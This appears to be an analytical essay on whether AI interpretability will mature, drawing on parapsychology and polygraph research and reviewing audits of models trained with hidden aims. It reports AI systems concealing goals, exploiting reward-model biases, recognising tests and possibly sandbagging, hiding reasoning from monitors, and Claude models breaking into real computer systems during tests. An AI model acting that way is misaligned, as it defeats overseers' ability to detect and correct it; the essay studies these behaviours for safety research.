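In a ganzfeld experiment, a receiver sits in a reclining chair under red light with half a ping-pong ball over each eye and white noise in her headphones. In another room, a sender looks at a randomly chosen picture and tries to transmit it. The receiver spends 15 to 30 minutes describing whatever comes to mind. She then looks at four pictures, including the sender's, and picks the one that best fits her description. Guessing would produce a hit rate of 25%.

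In 1985 Charles Honorton, who had pioneered these experiments, pooled 28 studies and found a hit rate of 35% or more. The psychologist Ray Hyman criticised the studies' methods. The two were about to publish another round of their argument when they met at a conference and decided to write a paper together. In *A Joint Communiqué* (1986), they agreed that selective reporting could not reasonably explain the overall result, but disagreed about whether the result was evidence of telepathy. Hyman thought that studies with poor randomisation had better results. Honorton rated the studies differently and found no such link. Both accepted that the existing data couldn't settle the question, and that answering it would take stricter experiments by a wider range of researchers, including sceptics.

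They also agreed on rules for those experiments. Receivers should judge a duplicate set of pictures, so that marks from the sender's hands can't reveal the target. Researchers should document how they chose each target and name their main statistical tests in advance. Honorton calculated how an extra test raises the number of hits needed for significance. In 20 trials, 9 hits are significant (*p* = 0.041) if hits are the only measure, but a researcher who also tests how highly receivers ranked the target needs 10.

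Honorton's next experiments, in which a computer selected the targets, had a hit rate of 32.2%. In *Does Psi Exist?* (1999), Milton and Wiseman combined 30 newer studies from seven laboratories that followed the same guidelines. The average effect was equivalent to a hit rate of about 25.6%, which chance could easily explain. Storm and Ertel added older studies to these and replied, under the same title, that the effect does replicate. The statistician Jessica Utts got a significant result from the 30 studies alone by pooling their trials instead of averaging over studies. She counted 327 hits in 1,198 trials, or 27.3% (*p* = 0.036).

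Bierman, Spottiswoode and Bijl (2016), in *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis*, tried to estimate how much of the effect questionable research practices could explain, such as counting a promising pilot study as part of the main experiment or relabelling a disappointing start as a pilot. They simulated 78 studies whose researchers did such things about as often as psychologists admit to in surveys. The real studies had a hit rate of 31%. Questionable practices alone couldn't reproduce the data, but questionable practices plus a true hit rate of 27% fitted well. On this estimate, the practices account for about two-thirds of the excess over chance. The rest could be due to telepathy or to a flaw that the simulation left out.

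In *Stage 2 Registered Report*, the latest large meta-analysis, the proponents Tressoldi and Storm (2024) combined 113 results from 1974 to 2020 and found a small average effect of about 0.08. The median was only 0.017, with a margin of error that included zero. They call the median uninformative because the studies vary so much, but it suggests that a minority of studies produced most of the effect. They also report that the estimate has been stable since about 1997, which counts against the idea that better methods have been steadily eliminating the effect, though two decades of further work did not make it larger either.

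### Precognition under audit

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. In the first, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture, and they were right 53.1% of the time, even though the computer picked the side only after the guess. Another experiment suggested that an exercise done after a memory test could improve performance on the test. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) reported three attempts to repeat the memory experiment, with 150 participants in total, and found no effect. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) then pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and still found an effect.

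Sceptics could always blame positive results on sloppy methods, and believers could blame negative ones on hostile experimenters. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, therefore asked 15 experts who accepted Bem's interpretation and 14 who rejected it to agree on the design of a new version of his first experiment. The software sent every guess straight to a public archive, and outside auditors monitored the work. Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time.

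Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project*, repeated the experiment with 26,483 people. They also had a random number generator make guesses in place of a person, which would expose any bias in the software. Their first study found no precognition, but an unplanned analysis suggested that people did slightly worse than chance with erotic pictures. A second study, designed to test this, found the same effect, with 49.65% correct guesses (*p* = 0.013). In many fields, an unexpected result that held up in a planned replication would be enough to publish as a finding. Walleczek and colleagues ran a third study, in which 50.07% of 217,800 guesses were correct. A study of that size would detect a shift as large as the second study's about nine times in ten, so they are probably right that the second result was a false positive.

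Walleczek and colleagues conclude that parapsychology is still at the exploratory stage after more than 100 years of laboratory work. Yet the field would look healthy if judged by its conduct. Its journals publish null results, and in the 1970s one was already using an early form of registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before anyone knows the results.

Good controls and open correction are weak evidence that a field will succeed, because researchers can adopt them whether or not there is anything to find. Goodfire narrowed its claim about neurons, and outsiders quickly checked part of it, which was a good sign about the researchers but didn't make the claim true. Parapsychologists lack an effect that other people can reliably produce under strict conditions, whereas interpretability has several, including the curve detectors that researchers built by hand in 2020.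 The comparison is therefore unfair to interpretability as a whole, although it may fit individual methods.

### What a lie detector measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. In one common test, the examiner asks relevant questions, which are about the matter under investigation, and comparison questions that make most people uneasy, such as whether they have ever stolen something small from work. The theory is that honest people react more strongly to the comparison questions and liars to the relevant ones. But an honest person who fears a false accusation may react just as a liar does.

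The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence for the US government. It found 57 usable studies, all of tests about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It measured accuracy with a score like the AUROC used for probes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. The Council concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". At a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%, the share of liars caught ranged from 43% to 100% across studies.

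Even these figures are probably too high. To measure the test's accuracy in the field, researchers need to know who was lying, and they often rely on confessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 liars take the test and 60 fail. The examiner presses those 60 until 30 confess, while the 40 who passed go home without confessing. A study that included only confessed liars would report that the test caught 30 out of 30.

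The National Research Council also wrote that polygraph research "has not progressed over time in the manner of a typical scientific field". Newer studies did not find higher accuracy than older ones, and researchers had never seriously tested the theory behind the method. Supporters now claim at least 90% accuracy. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) rejects that claim and reports that the quality of the research had changed little since 2003.

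### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Screening is harder than investigating a crime because the examiner has no specific event to ask about and nearly everyone is innocent. The Council illustrated this with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy score of 0.90, which is higher than it expected from a real polygraph.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
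|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The last column follows from the formula that geneticists used for significant results, prior odds × power / α, with the share of spies who fail as the power and the share of loyal employees who fail as α. With the suspicious threshold, the odds that someone who fails is a spy are 10/9,990 × 0.8/0.16, or about 1 to 200. If half of the people tested were guilty, as is common in studies of specific incidents, the odds at the same threshold would be 5 to 1, so about 83% of the people who failed would be guilty. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but the first has 999 loyal employees for every spy, so even a modest error rate means that far more loyal employees than spies fail.

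The lenient threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but declaring everyone loyal without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. The test would also pass 8 of the 10 spies, who could then point to their results. The Council worried that officials who trusted such results would relax other security measures. In October 2006, the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped using the polygraph for general screening, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007).

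Even a much better detector could not verify that there are no spies. The probes that detected a planted backdoor in the sleeper-agent experiments had an AUROC above 0.99. If the scores of spies and loyal employees follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.99 that catches 8 of the 10 spies will also flag about 70 loyal employees. That is far fewer than 1,598, and few enough to investigate further, but the test would still miss two spies.

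The arithmetic applies most directly to a monitor that reads millions of a model's outputs, few of them deceptive. It is less useful for judging whether a given model has a hidden aim, because nobody knows what share of models have one.

### What deceptive AI shares with a spy

A spy has a strong reason to beat the polygraph, and a model with a hidden aim would have a similar reason to pass a safety test. The National Research Council noted that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph records, and that some of these tricks work in the laboratory. A model may not need to know about its detector to evade it. If developers keep retraining the model until the detector stops reacting, they may end up with a model whose deception the detector doesn't detect.

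The deceptions that a polygraph or a probe misses are also hard to count, because an agency rarely learns that an employee who passed was a spy, and a developer may never learn that a model that passed had a hidden aim. Both tests may also respond to something that merely accompanies deception, such as fear in the case of the polygraph. A probe might respond to the topic of the conversation, or to the fact that the model is writing fiction about a liar.

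But interpretability researchers can read, rerun and alter the whole network, which gives them an advantage over polygraph examiners as well as brain-imaging researchers. They can also question a fresh copy of a model each time, with no memory of earlier interviews, which is impossible with a spy. And they can build test models with hidden aims they chose themselves.

These large advantages make it unlikely that interpretability will stagnate as polygraph research did, but they don't remove the problem entirely. Researchers can read every number in a model without understanding what it means. Rerunning a detector on the same input repeats any mistakes, so researchers have to vary the situation or use a different method. An aim planted by researchers may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training, much as a student's lie about a mock theft differs from a spy's.

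### Choosing the comparison

Parapsychology and the polygraph failed for different reasons. Researchers running a ganzfeld experiment know which picture was the target, so they can score every guess, but they have no established effect. Polygraph researchers have an effect but usually can't find out who was lying. Whether interpretability resembles these cases or genetics therefore depends on the specific interpretability claim.

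| Case | Is there an effect that survives strict tests? | Can researchers find out the truth? | Might the subject resist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics of depression | Yes, in very large samples | Mostly, by testing a second sample | No |
| Ganzfeld telepathy | No | Yes | No |
| Polygraph screening | Only for specific incidents | Rarely | Yes |
| Explaining a behaviour that researchers can observe in a network | Yes, in some cases | Often, by intervening | Probably not |
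| Detecting a hidden aim in a network | Yes, for planted aims | Only in test models | Yes |

Explaining a model's observable behaviour resembles genetics. Detecting a hidden aim is closer to the polygraph, except that researchers can look inside the model and intervene. The most important feature is probably whether researchers can find out when they were wrong, because otherwise they have little chance to improve.

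A critic could fairly object that anyone can get the forecast they want by choosing the reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The recovery rate for troubled fields is 100% if the class is genetics and brain imaging, 0% if it is parapsychology and the polygraph, and 50% if it includes all four, but only because somebody chose two successes and two failures. Sorting cases by their features helps less than it seems to, because people can choose the features too. For example, an optimist will emphasise that researchers can read and alter the whole network, while a pessimist will emphasise that the network may be trying to fool them.

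The objection rules out using these four cases to calculate a probability. It matters less when a comparison is used only to identify a specific weakness that researchers can then look for in interpretability, such as a detector that nobody has tested against known answers. Estimating a probability would require a list of troubled fields chosen without regard to how they turned out, much as Mizrahi sampled scientific theories at random. Nobody appears to have made such a list.

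## What interpretability contributes to safety assessments today

By late 2026, interpretability researchers were regularly contributing to safety assessments, mostly in a supporting role. They check whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed it is being tested, and they help explain misbehaviour that has already been found. In contests where auditors try to uncover an aim planted in a model, tools that look inside the model have helped, but auditors have often done as well or better without them. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have stopped treating a complete explanation of a network as their main goal, and now favour work that safety staff can use soon.

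### Audits of models with a planted aim

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden aim is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The researchers gave a chatbot a hidden aim involving *reward models*, the separate networks that developers often use in training to score a chatbot's answers roughly as people would. They invented 52 biases for these reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and trained the chatbot on documents that described them. Then they trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it did so. The chatbot also exploited biases that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

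Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using SAEs, attempts to trick the model into revealing itself, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model, and it failed.

This is good evidence that auditors can uncover an aim a model conceals, but weak evidence that they need interpretability to do it. The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, and the losing team had neither, so the contest can't separate the effects of the two. Even if access made no difference, a single failure would have a one in four chance of falling on the team without it. The training data also described the biases outright, which is why searching it by meaning was such a good baseline. A developer whose model had picked up an aim by accident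 would probably have no such documents to find.

Later experiments replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat an audit many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with SAE features among its tools found the same planted aim in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If attempts are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of ten succeeds, but somebody still has to recognise which report is right.

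*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as opposing AI regulation. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that need only the model's outputs, especially ones in which another model writes many varied prompts. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own didn't improve the agent's results. This matters because a developer who wants to audit every new version of a model will probably use agents.

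Another approach is to train the model to confess. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked, and tested whether they would also admit to hidden aims. The researchers gave a model an ordinary task and a secret instruction, such as to book only American Airlines flights although they cost far more. After the model had carried out the instruction, they asked it yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives, honesty, compliance and harm. In a harder version, they also gave the model a cover story that explained its suspicious actions without revealing the real aim. The trained models' answers identified hidden aims almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98, while ordinary models lied.

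That is an impressive result for a method that doesn't use activations. But the secret aim was in the model's instructions, where the model could read it, and a model may not have that kind of access to an aim it acquired in training. Auditors would also have to trust that the honesty training worked for the aim they are worried about. Internal methods may be more useful for checking a confession than as an alternative to interrogation.

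All of these audits may understate the value of internal tools, because auditors can still usually uncover planted aims by questioning the model in enough different ways. If models get better at concealment, methods that rely on what a model writes should lose effectiveness first. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to develop internal tools, but the audits don't yet provide evidence for it.

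### When a model recognises the test

Interpretability has been more clearly useful for checking behavioural tests. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with *steering*, which changes activations along a chosen direction while the model runs. In an invented example, three activations average (0.8, 0.1, 0.3) on prompts that look like tests and (0.2, 0.1, 0.3) on ordinary requests. The difference, (0.6, 0, 0), is a rough direction for "this is a test". Researchers can subtract it during a test so the model processes the test more like an ordinary request. With this kind of steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

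The true rate could be higher or lower than 8%. Steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, so the figure may be too low. But subtracting a direction can also disturb other things the model is doing, which may have inflated the figure. Only a comparison with random directions of the same strength can show how much of the rise comes from that disturbance. Even this imprecise measurement was useful because it showed that a perfect score couldn't be taken at face value, which Anthropic's staff would have had trouble establishing from the model's behaviour alone.

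The method also requires very little understanding of the network. A direction calculated from averages is close to a linear probe, which Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls "the dumbest possible technique". The guide bases its list of techniques, loosely and indirectly, on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026. Developers publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities and risks, and outsiders now need a glossary to follow the interpretability work in them.

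Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might ignore a warning in a cybersecurity test, for example, because it assumes the test measures how well it can break in. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of test awareness, for example by steering, rather than assume that real behaviour is somewhat worse than test behaviour. OpenAI also found that models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests remain useful for comparing models.

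Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic concedes its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might also *sandbag*, or do badly on purpose. Steering against the directions researchers have found for test awareness doesn't help with awareness they have missed.

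### A risk report and its outside review

Test awareness bears directly on the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One of the report's main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious hidden aim that broadly affects a model's behaviour, is very unlikely in the models it covers. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims. It says that experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each make such an aim unlikely. It says that its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of how it actually trained the models each make the aim only "somewhat unlikely".

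The conclusion is stronger than any of the four claims that support it. Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but this depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a hidden aim start at 1 to 4 and that each line of evidence cuts them to a third. Four independent lines bring the probability down to about 0.3%. If experience with earlier models and the current assessment both relied on tests that the models recognised, those two lines might provide no evidence, and the probability would be about 2.7%.

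Internal evidence is valuable in a safety assessment even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, because it can fail for different reasons. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis that its models may be more aware of being tested, and better at acting covertly, than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summarizes the review as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

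Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent, but they couldn't rerun a probe or steer a model to check the measurements. Their review therefore doesn't independently confirm anything Anthropic found inside its models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced wider access for independent evaluators, and expects different terms in future.

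### Explaining what a model has already done

Interpretability can also help after something has gone wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests from the same outside partner. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

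Anthropic found the incidents by reading text. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, identified three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search missed, and staff noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2%, and found no other cases as severe. For a search of this size, a simple filter followed by a language model makes more sense than a detailed analysis of activations.

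Finding the cases did not show what the models believed when they broke in. If Claude was convinced it was in a simulation, the main failure was the configuration error, but if it suspected the systems were real and went ahead anyway, the problem is much worse. According to thezvi, critics have attacked Anthropic for a letter to Congress that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and the company later walked the letter back.

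Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that safety investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A transcript may not show this, because a model doesn't write down everything that influences its actions. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into these investigations.

Such a case suits interpretability well because the question is narrow and researchers can replay the exact transcript. They can steer the model towards treating the target as real and see whether it still attacks. They can't check a probe's reading of the incident against a known answer, but they can test the probe on the same model in harmless cases where the instructions state whether a system is real or simulated. If the probe can't distinguish those cases, its reading of the incident is very weak evidence.

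### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would instead work on whatever seemed most likely to make advanced AI safe, and use interpretability where it helped. The team said it changed direction partly because rapid progress in AI had created new problems and opportunities. It also thought that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding of models, and that a nearly complete understanding remained far out of reach.

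The team acknowledged that it had spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and had mostly measured how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active entries. Nobody knew how low the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful, though lower error looked like progress. The team said that about six months after Anthropic's influential 2023 results, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make arbitrary activations readable. It learned much more from practical tests, such as comparing SAE probes with linear probes.

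It therefore recommends that most projects have a *proxy task*, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal. Success on the task should convince the researchers that they have got closer to that goal. Lowering reconstruction error doesn't meet this standard, but getting a model to reveal how it behaves when it doesn't notice it is being tested does, and the team uses Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. It also advises researchers to prefer simple methods over complicated ones.

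This is very good advice for a field that has often skipped baselines. It can still go wrong if researchers keep working on a task that no longer represents the real problem.

The team said that complete reverse-engineering was not useless and might still succeed with enough time and investment, and it did not tell others to abandon it. It also allowed for curiosity-driven projects, provided that researchers regularly return to a task that can reveal their mistakes. But it acknowledged that its new programme was no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense.

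### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had historically tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. He says that over the past year it had moved towards research that could affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

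DeepMind's team focused on what the old approach had failed to deliver, but Lindsey starts from a growing demand for interpretability. Safety staff need to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, explain it afterwards, and predict how training will change a model. Incidents such as the break-ins have also created a need for explanations the public can understand.

His other main reason is that written reasoning may be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can read these steps for signs of trouble. This works only if the important steps appear in the text. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder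 to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

This makes methods that read activations directly more important, but not more accurate. A monitor for unwritten reasoning is also harder to test, because researchers have no written reasoning to compare with its output. One way to test it is to give a model problems whose intermediate steps researchers already know, forbid it to write them down, and see whether the monitor recovers them. The Jacobian lens has done well on such tests, though they hardly measure false positives.

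Anthropic still does basic research. Lindsey says the team will keep studying model cognition and how models generalise from their training, at several levels of abstraction. It also continues to improve its tools. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version of the lens that can directly replace the original, and they released the code and ready-made lenses.

### OpenAI brings in Goodfire

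OpenAI relies more openly on behavioural evidence. *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed sets of tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI has turned partly to outsiders for evidence from inside its models. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with the independent assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the startup that claimed neurons are readable.

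According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use the company's own platform to analyse models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. The post also quotes OpenAI's description of the access outsiders can get, which may include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on the assessment. This is far more access than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

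OpenAI also has less than a veto over Apollo's findings. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and one of the claims it will assess is that reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

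Goodfire's assessment will also demonstrate the company's own product, so the findings will be most convincing if Goodfire reports how many of the platform's warnings were false and whether a simple probe or transcript search would have found the same problems.

### Retreat or sensible narrowing

These changes can look like a retreat. Two of the teams that did most to promote SAEs no longer make full decomposition their main goal, and a safety plan that depends on an exhaustive account of a model has lost much of its support. Some critics of DeepMind's change of direction fear that demanding near-term usefulness will stop researchers from making the most important discoveries. They argue that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their work would change the world. The objection has some force, but researchers did plenty of curiosity-driven work in the decade before 2026, and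 its results often remained in doubt until somebody tried to use them.

The changes also look like a sensible response to disappointment. A claim that steering can expose behaviour hidden by test awareness is much more modest than a promise to explain a whole network, but other people can check it now. Lindsey's range of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028, so outsiders will soon be able to ask which new projects affected a safety decision. Neither team has kept its old goal and just postponed the date, which would have been a worse sign.

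For detecting and investigating problems, "narrowing" is the better word, because both teams now measure their work against problems that safety staff have. For verification, "retreat" is more accurate, because a method that catches some hidden behaviour within 18 months could be very valuable without bringing anyone closer to showing that nothing else is hidden. Verification is a longer project, and it now depends more on universities, startups and whatever basic research the large laboratories continue to fund. Outsiders will have to do most of their work on it using open models.

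## The arguments for failure and for maturation

The argument that interpretability has failed is strong for one goal, explaining a whole network by building up from its smallest parts, but much weaker for the field in general. The argument that it is maturing rests on some real successes, but its supporters could use parts of it to excuse almost any track record.

### Fifteen years of disappointing methods

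In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue, based on the field's record, that mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources and that planners should assume it won't work. They say that companies and institutes have tried one method after another for a decade and a half, that none has held up over time, and that the returns are "roughly nonexistent".

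Their list of failures includes saliency maps, SAEs, labels for BERT's neurons and a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of internal parts that seemed to be involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's performance less well, so other parts must have been involved too.

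The list is selective. Saliency maps don't identify a network's internal parts, so they are weak evidence about mechanistic research, and some passed the test that discredited others. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend *representation engineering*, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons or circuits. Hendrycks helped develop it, and the article lists only its successes. A fair comparison would apply the same controls to both approaches.

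Recent events support their preference anyway. Interpretability's clearest contribution to a safety assessment so far was steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The steering used a direction across many neurons and required very little knowledge of mechanisms.

### Complex systems and short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott's second argument doesn't depend on the record. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind. Any explanation short enough to grasp must therefore leave out most of the detail, including the rare cases where many of the dangers lie. Weather forecasters don't track single molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think neural network researchers should also start from large-scale patterns.

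A paragraph is about a billion times smaller than a terabyte, which matters only if one paragraph has to explain everything the model does. An account of how a model continues a repeated sequence can ignore most of its weights. The argument about rare cases is much stronger, because an explanation that covers ordinary inputs may not cover the unusual one that triggers a backdoor.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* offers the best reply. It agrees that understanding a network down to every neuron is neither likely nor desirable, but argues that complex systems often have a *separation of scales*. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without knowing about small irregularities in the steel's crystals, because they affect the bridge only through a few large-scale properties. Deception is also a large-scale behaviour. If only a handful of such behaviours are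 active at each word, checking for deception might take little effort.

The post calls this a "plausible myth" and doesn't claim that it is even 50% likely. A plausible account is enough to answer someone who says that complexity makes interpretability hopeless, but verification would require evidence that nothing important leaks between the scales.

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a more pessimistic version of the complexity argument. It suggests that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in the exact environment where it will act, which a developer would want to avoid with a dangerous model. But the post also says that coarse models have a realistic chance of making robust predictions, which leaves room for research on large-scale patterns.

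### Doing safety work without interpretability

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's argument would hold even if most interpretability results were true. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he claims that almost anything safety researchers want from interpretability is easier to get without it. He also argues that the field draws talented people away from more useful work. At the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on interpretability.

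Segerie predicted that if DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model, it would most likely have found it by ordinary prompting. So far this looks right. When an AI agent audited models with planted behaviours, it did best with tools that need only a model's outputs, and Anthropic found its models' real break-ins by searching transcripts.

Even Potts (2025), a defender of the field, made a similar concession in August, writing in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still had no safety success story to point to. He discusses the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, none of this required circuit analysis.

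The steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided one later that year. Segerie's main alternative, having developers monitor the reasoning that models write out in English, has also become less secure. He put the chance that this reasoning would be readable enough at about 60%, while the person who had proposed the idea put it at 20%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that their newest models reveal less in their written reasoning.

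His claim also depends on what counts as interpretability. Linear probes and SAEs both read activations, so a probe beating an SAE can be seen as one interpretability method beating another. Someone who regards a probe as an ordinary classifier that takes activations as input will count the same result as a win for the alternatives to interpretability.

A commenter under Segerie's post objected that he had mostly asserted the value of his alternatives instead of arguing for it. The criticism is fair, because the post's conclusion depends on comparing interpretability with those alternatives. Segerie later reviewed the post and said some of its claims were now wrong. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering. The failed SAE controls of 2025 suggest that he was right to be harsher about SAEs the first time.

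### Rewards for announcements

Another argument for failure is that researchers get much more money and attention for announcing results than for checking them, so they will keep making claims that go beyond the evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that support for the field should depend on its track record, not on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, but they don't examine how the grants were awarded.

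Segerie thinks that safety researchers judge interpretability more leniently than other research. In 2023, other researchers found effective attacks on leading language models without looking inside them. He suspects that the AI safety community would have been wildly excited if somebody had found such attacks by studying activations.

Stephen Casper quantified his disappointment with Anthropic's 2024 work on SAEs in Claude 3 Sonnet. Before Anthropic published it, he wrote down the probability *p* of each of several achievements. *EIS XIII* (2024) then gives the work 1 − *p* points for each one it delivered and subtracts *p* points for each one it didn't. If the probabilities are right, the expected score for each achievement is *p*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)*p* = 0.

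Anthropic's work scored −0.74, a small shortfall. With four predictions at even odds, luck alone would typically move the score by about 1. Casper's criticism of the content was more damaging. He said the work presented illustrative examples and cherry-picked proofs of concept, and had yet to show that SAEs could compete with other ways of finding and fixing faults in a model. Comparisons with linear probes in 2025 supported his criticism.

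Incentives like these exist in every science, and some laboratories have worked against them. DeepMind's team published its own negative results, and Anthropic asked a competitor's employee to review its research in public. These incentives are a good reason to discount a headline until outsiders have checked it, but not to stop the research, because funders could pay for more checking instead.

### How well induction heads have held up

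A single important result that has lasted would refute the claim that nothing has stood the test of time. The best candidate is the induction head, the part of a language model that continues repeated sequences. Barez and colleagues describe how it works in a small model that has just read A B C A B. An earlier attention head copies information about each item to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, the induction head uses that information to locate C and predicts that C comes next.

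*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defined induction heads by their copying behaviour. It also claimed that they play a major role in *in-context learning*, a model's ability to do better by using material in its prompt. Because the paper kept the definition separate from this broader claim, other people could check each.

The copying behavior of induction heads has replicated well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head should score about 0.011. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced its findings about how these heads form across five random starting points, and noted that the heads copy imperfectly.

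Researchers have had to narrow the broader claim. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) disabled a few induction heads in two larger models. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing, and examples in the prompt helped the models much less on language tasks.

That supports the original paper, but *Reading Without a Reader* also disabled the feed-forward block in the same layer as the best head, which did at least as much damage. In the smallest model, the measure of in-context learning fell by 2.16 without the block and 1.41 without the head. Models with stronger induction heads also tended to learn more from context, but with only eight models, the correlation of 0.57 wasn't significant (*p* = 0.139).

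In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of head, which copies whole words by meaning instead of piece by piece. When they disabled the original kind, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Feucht and colleagues think the second kind may matter more for in-context learning in general.

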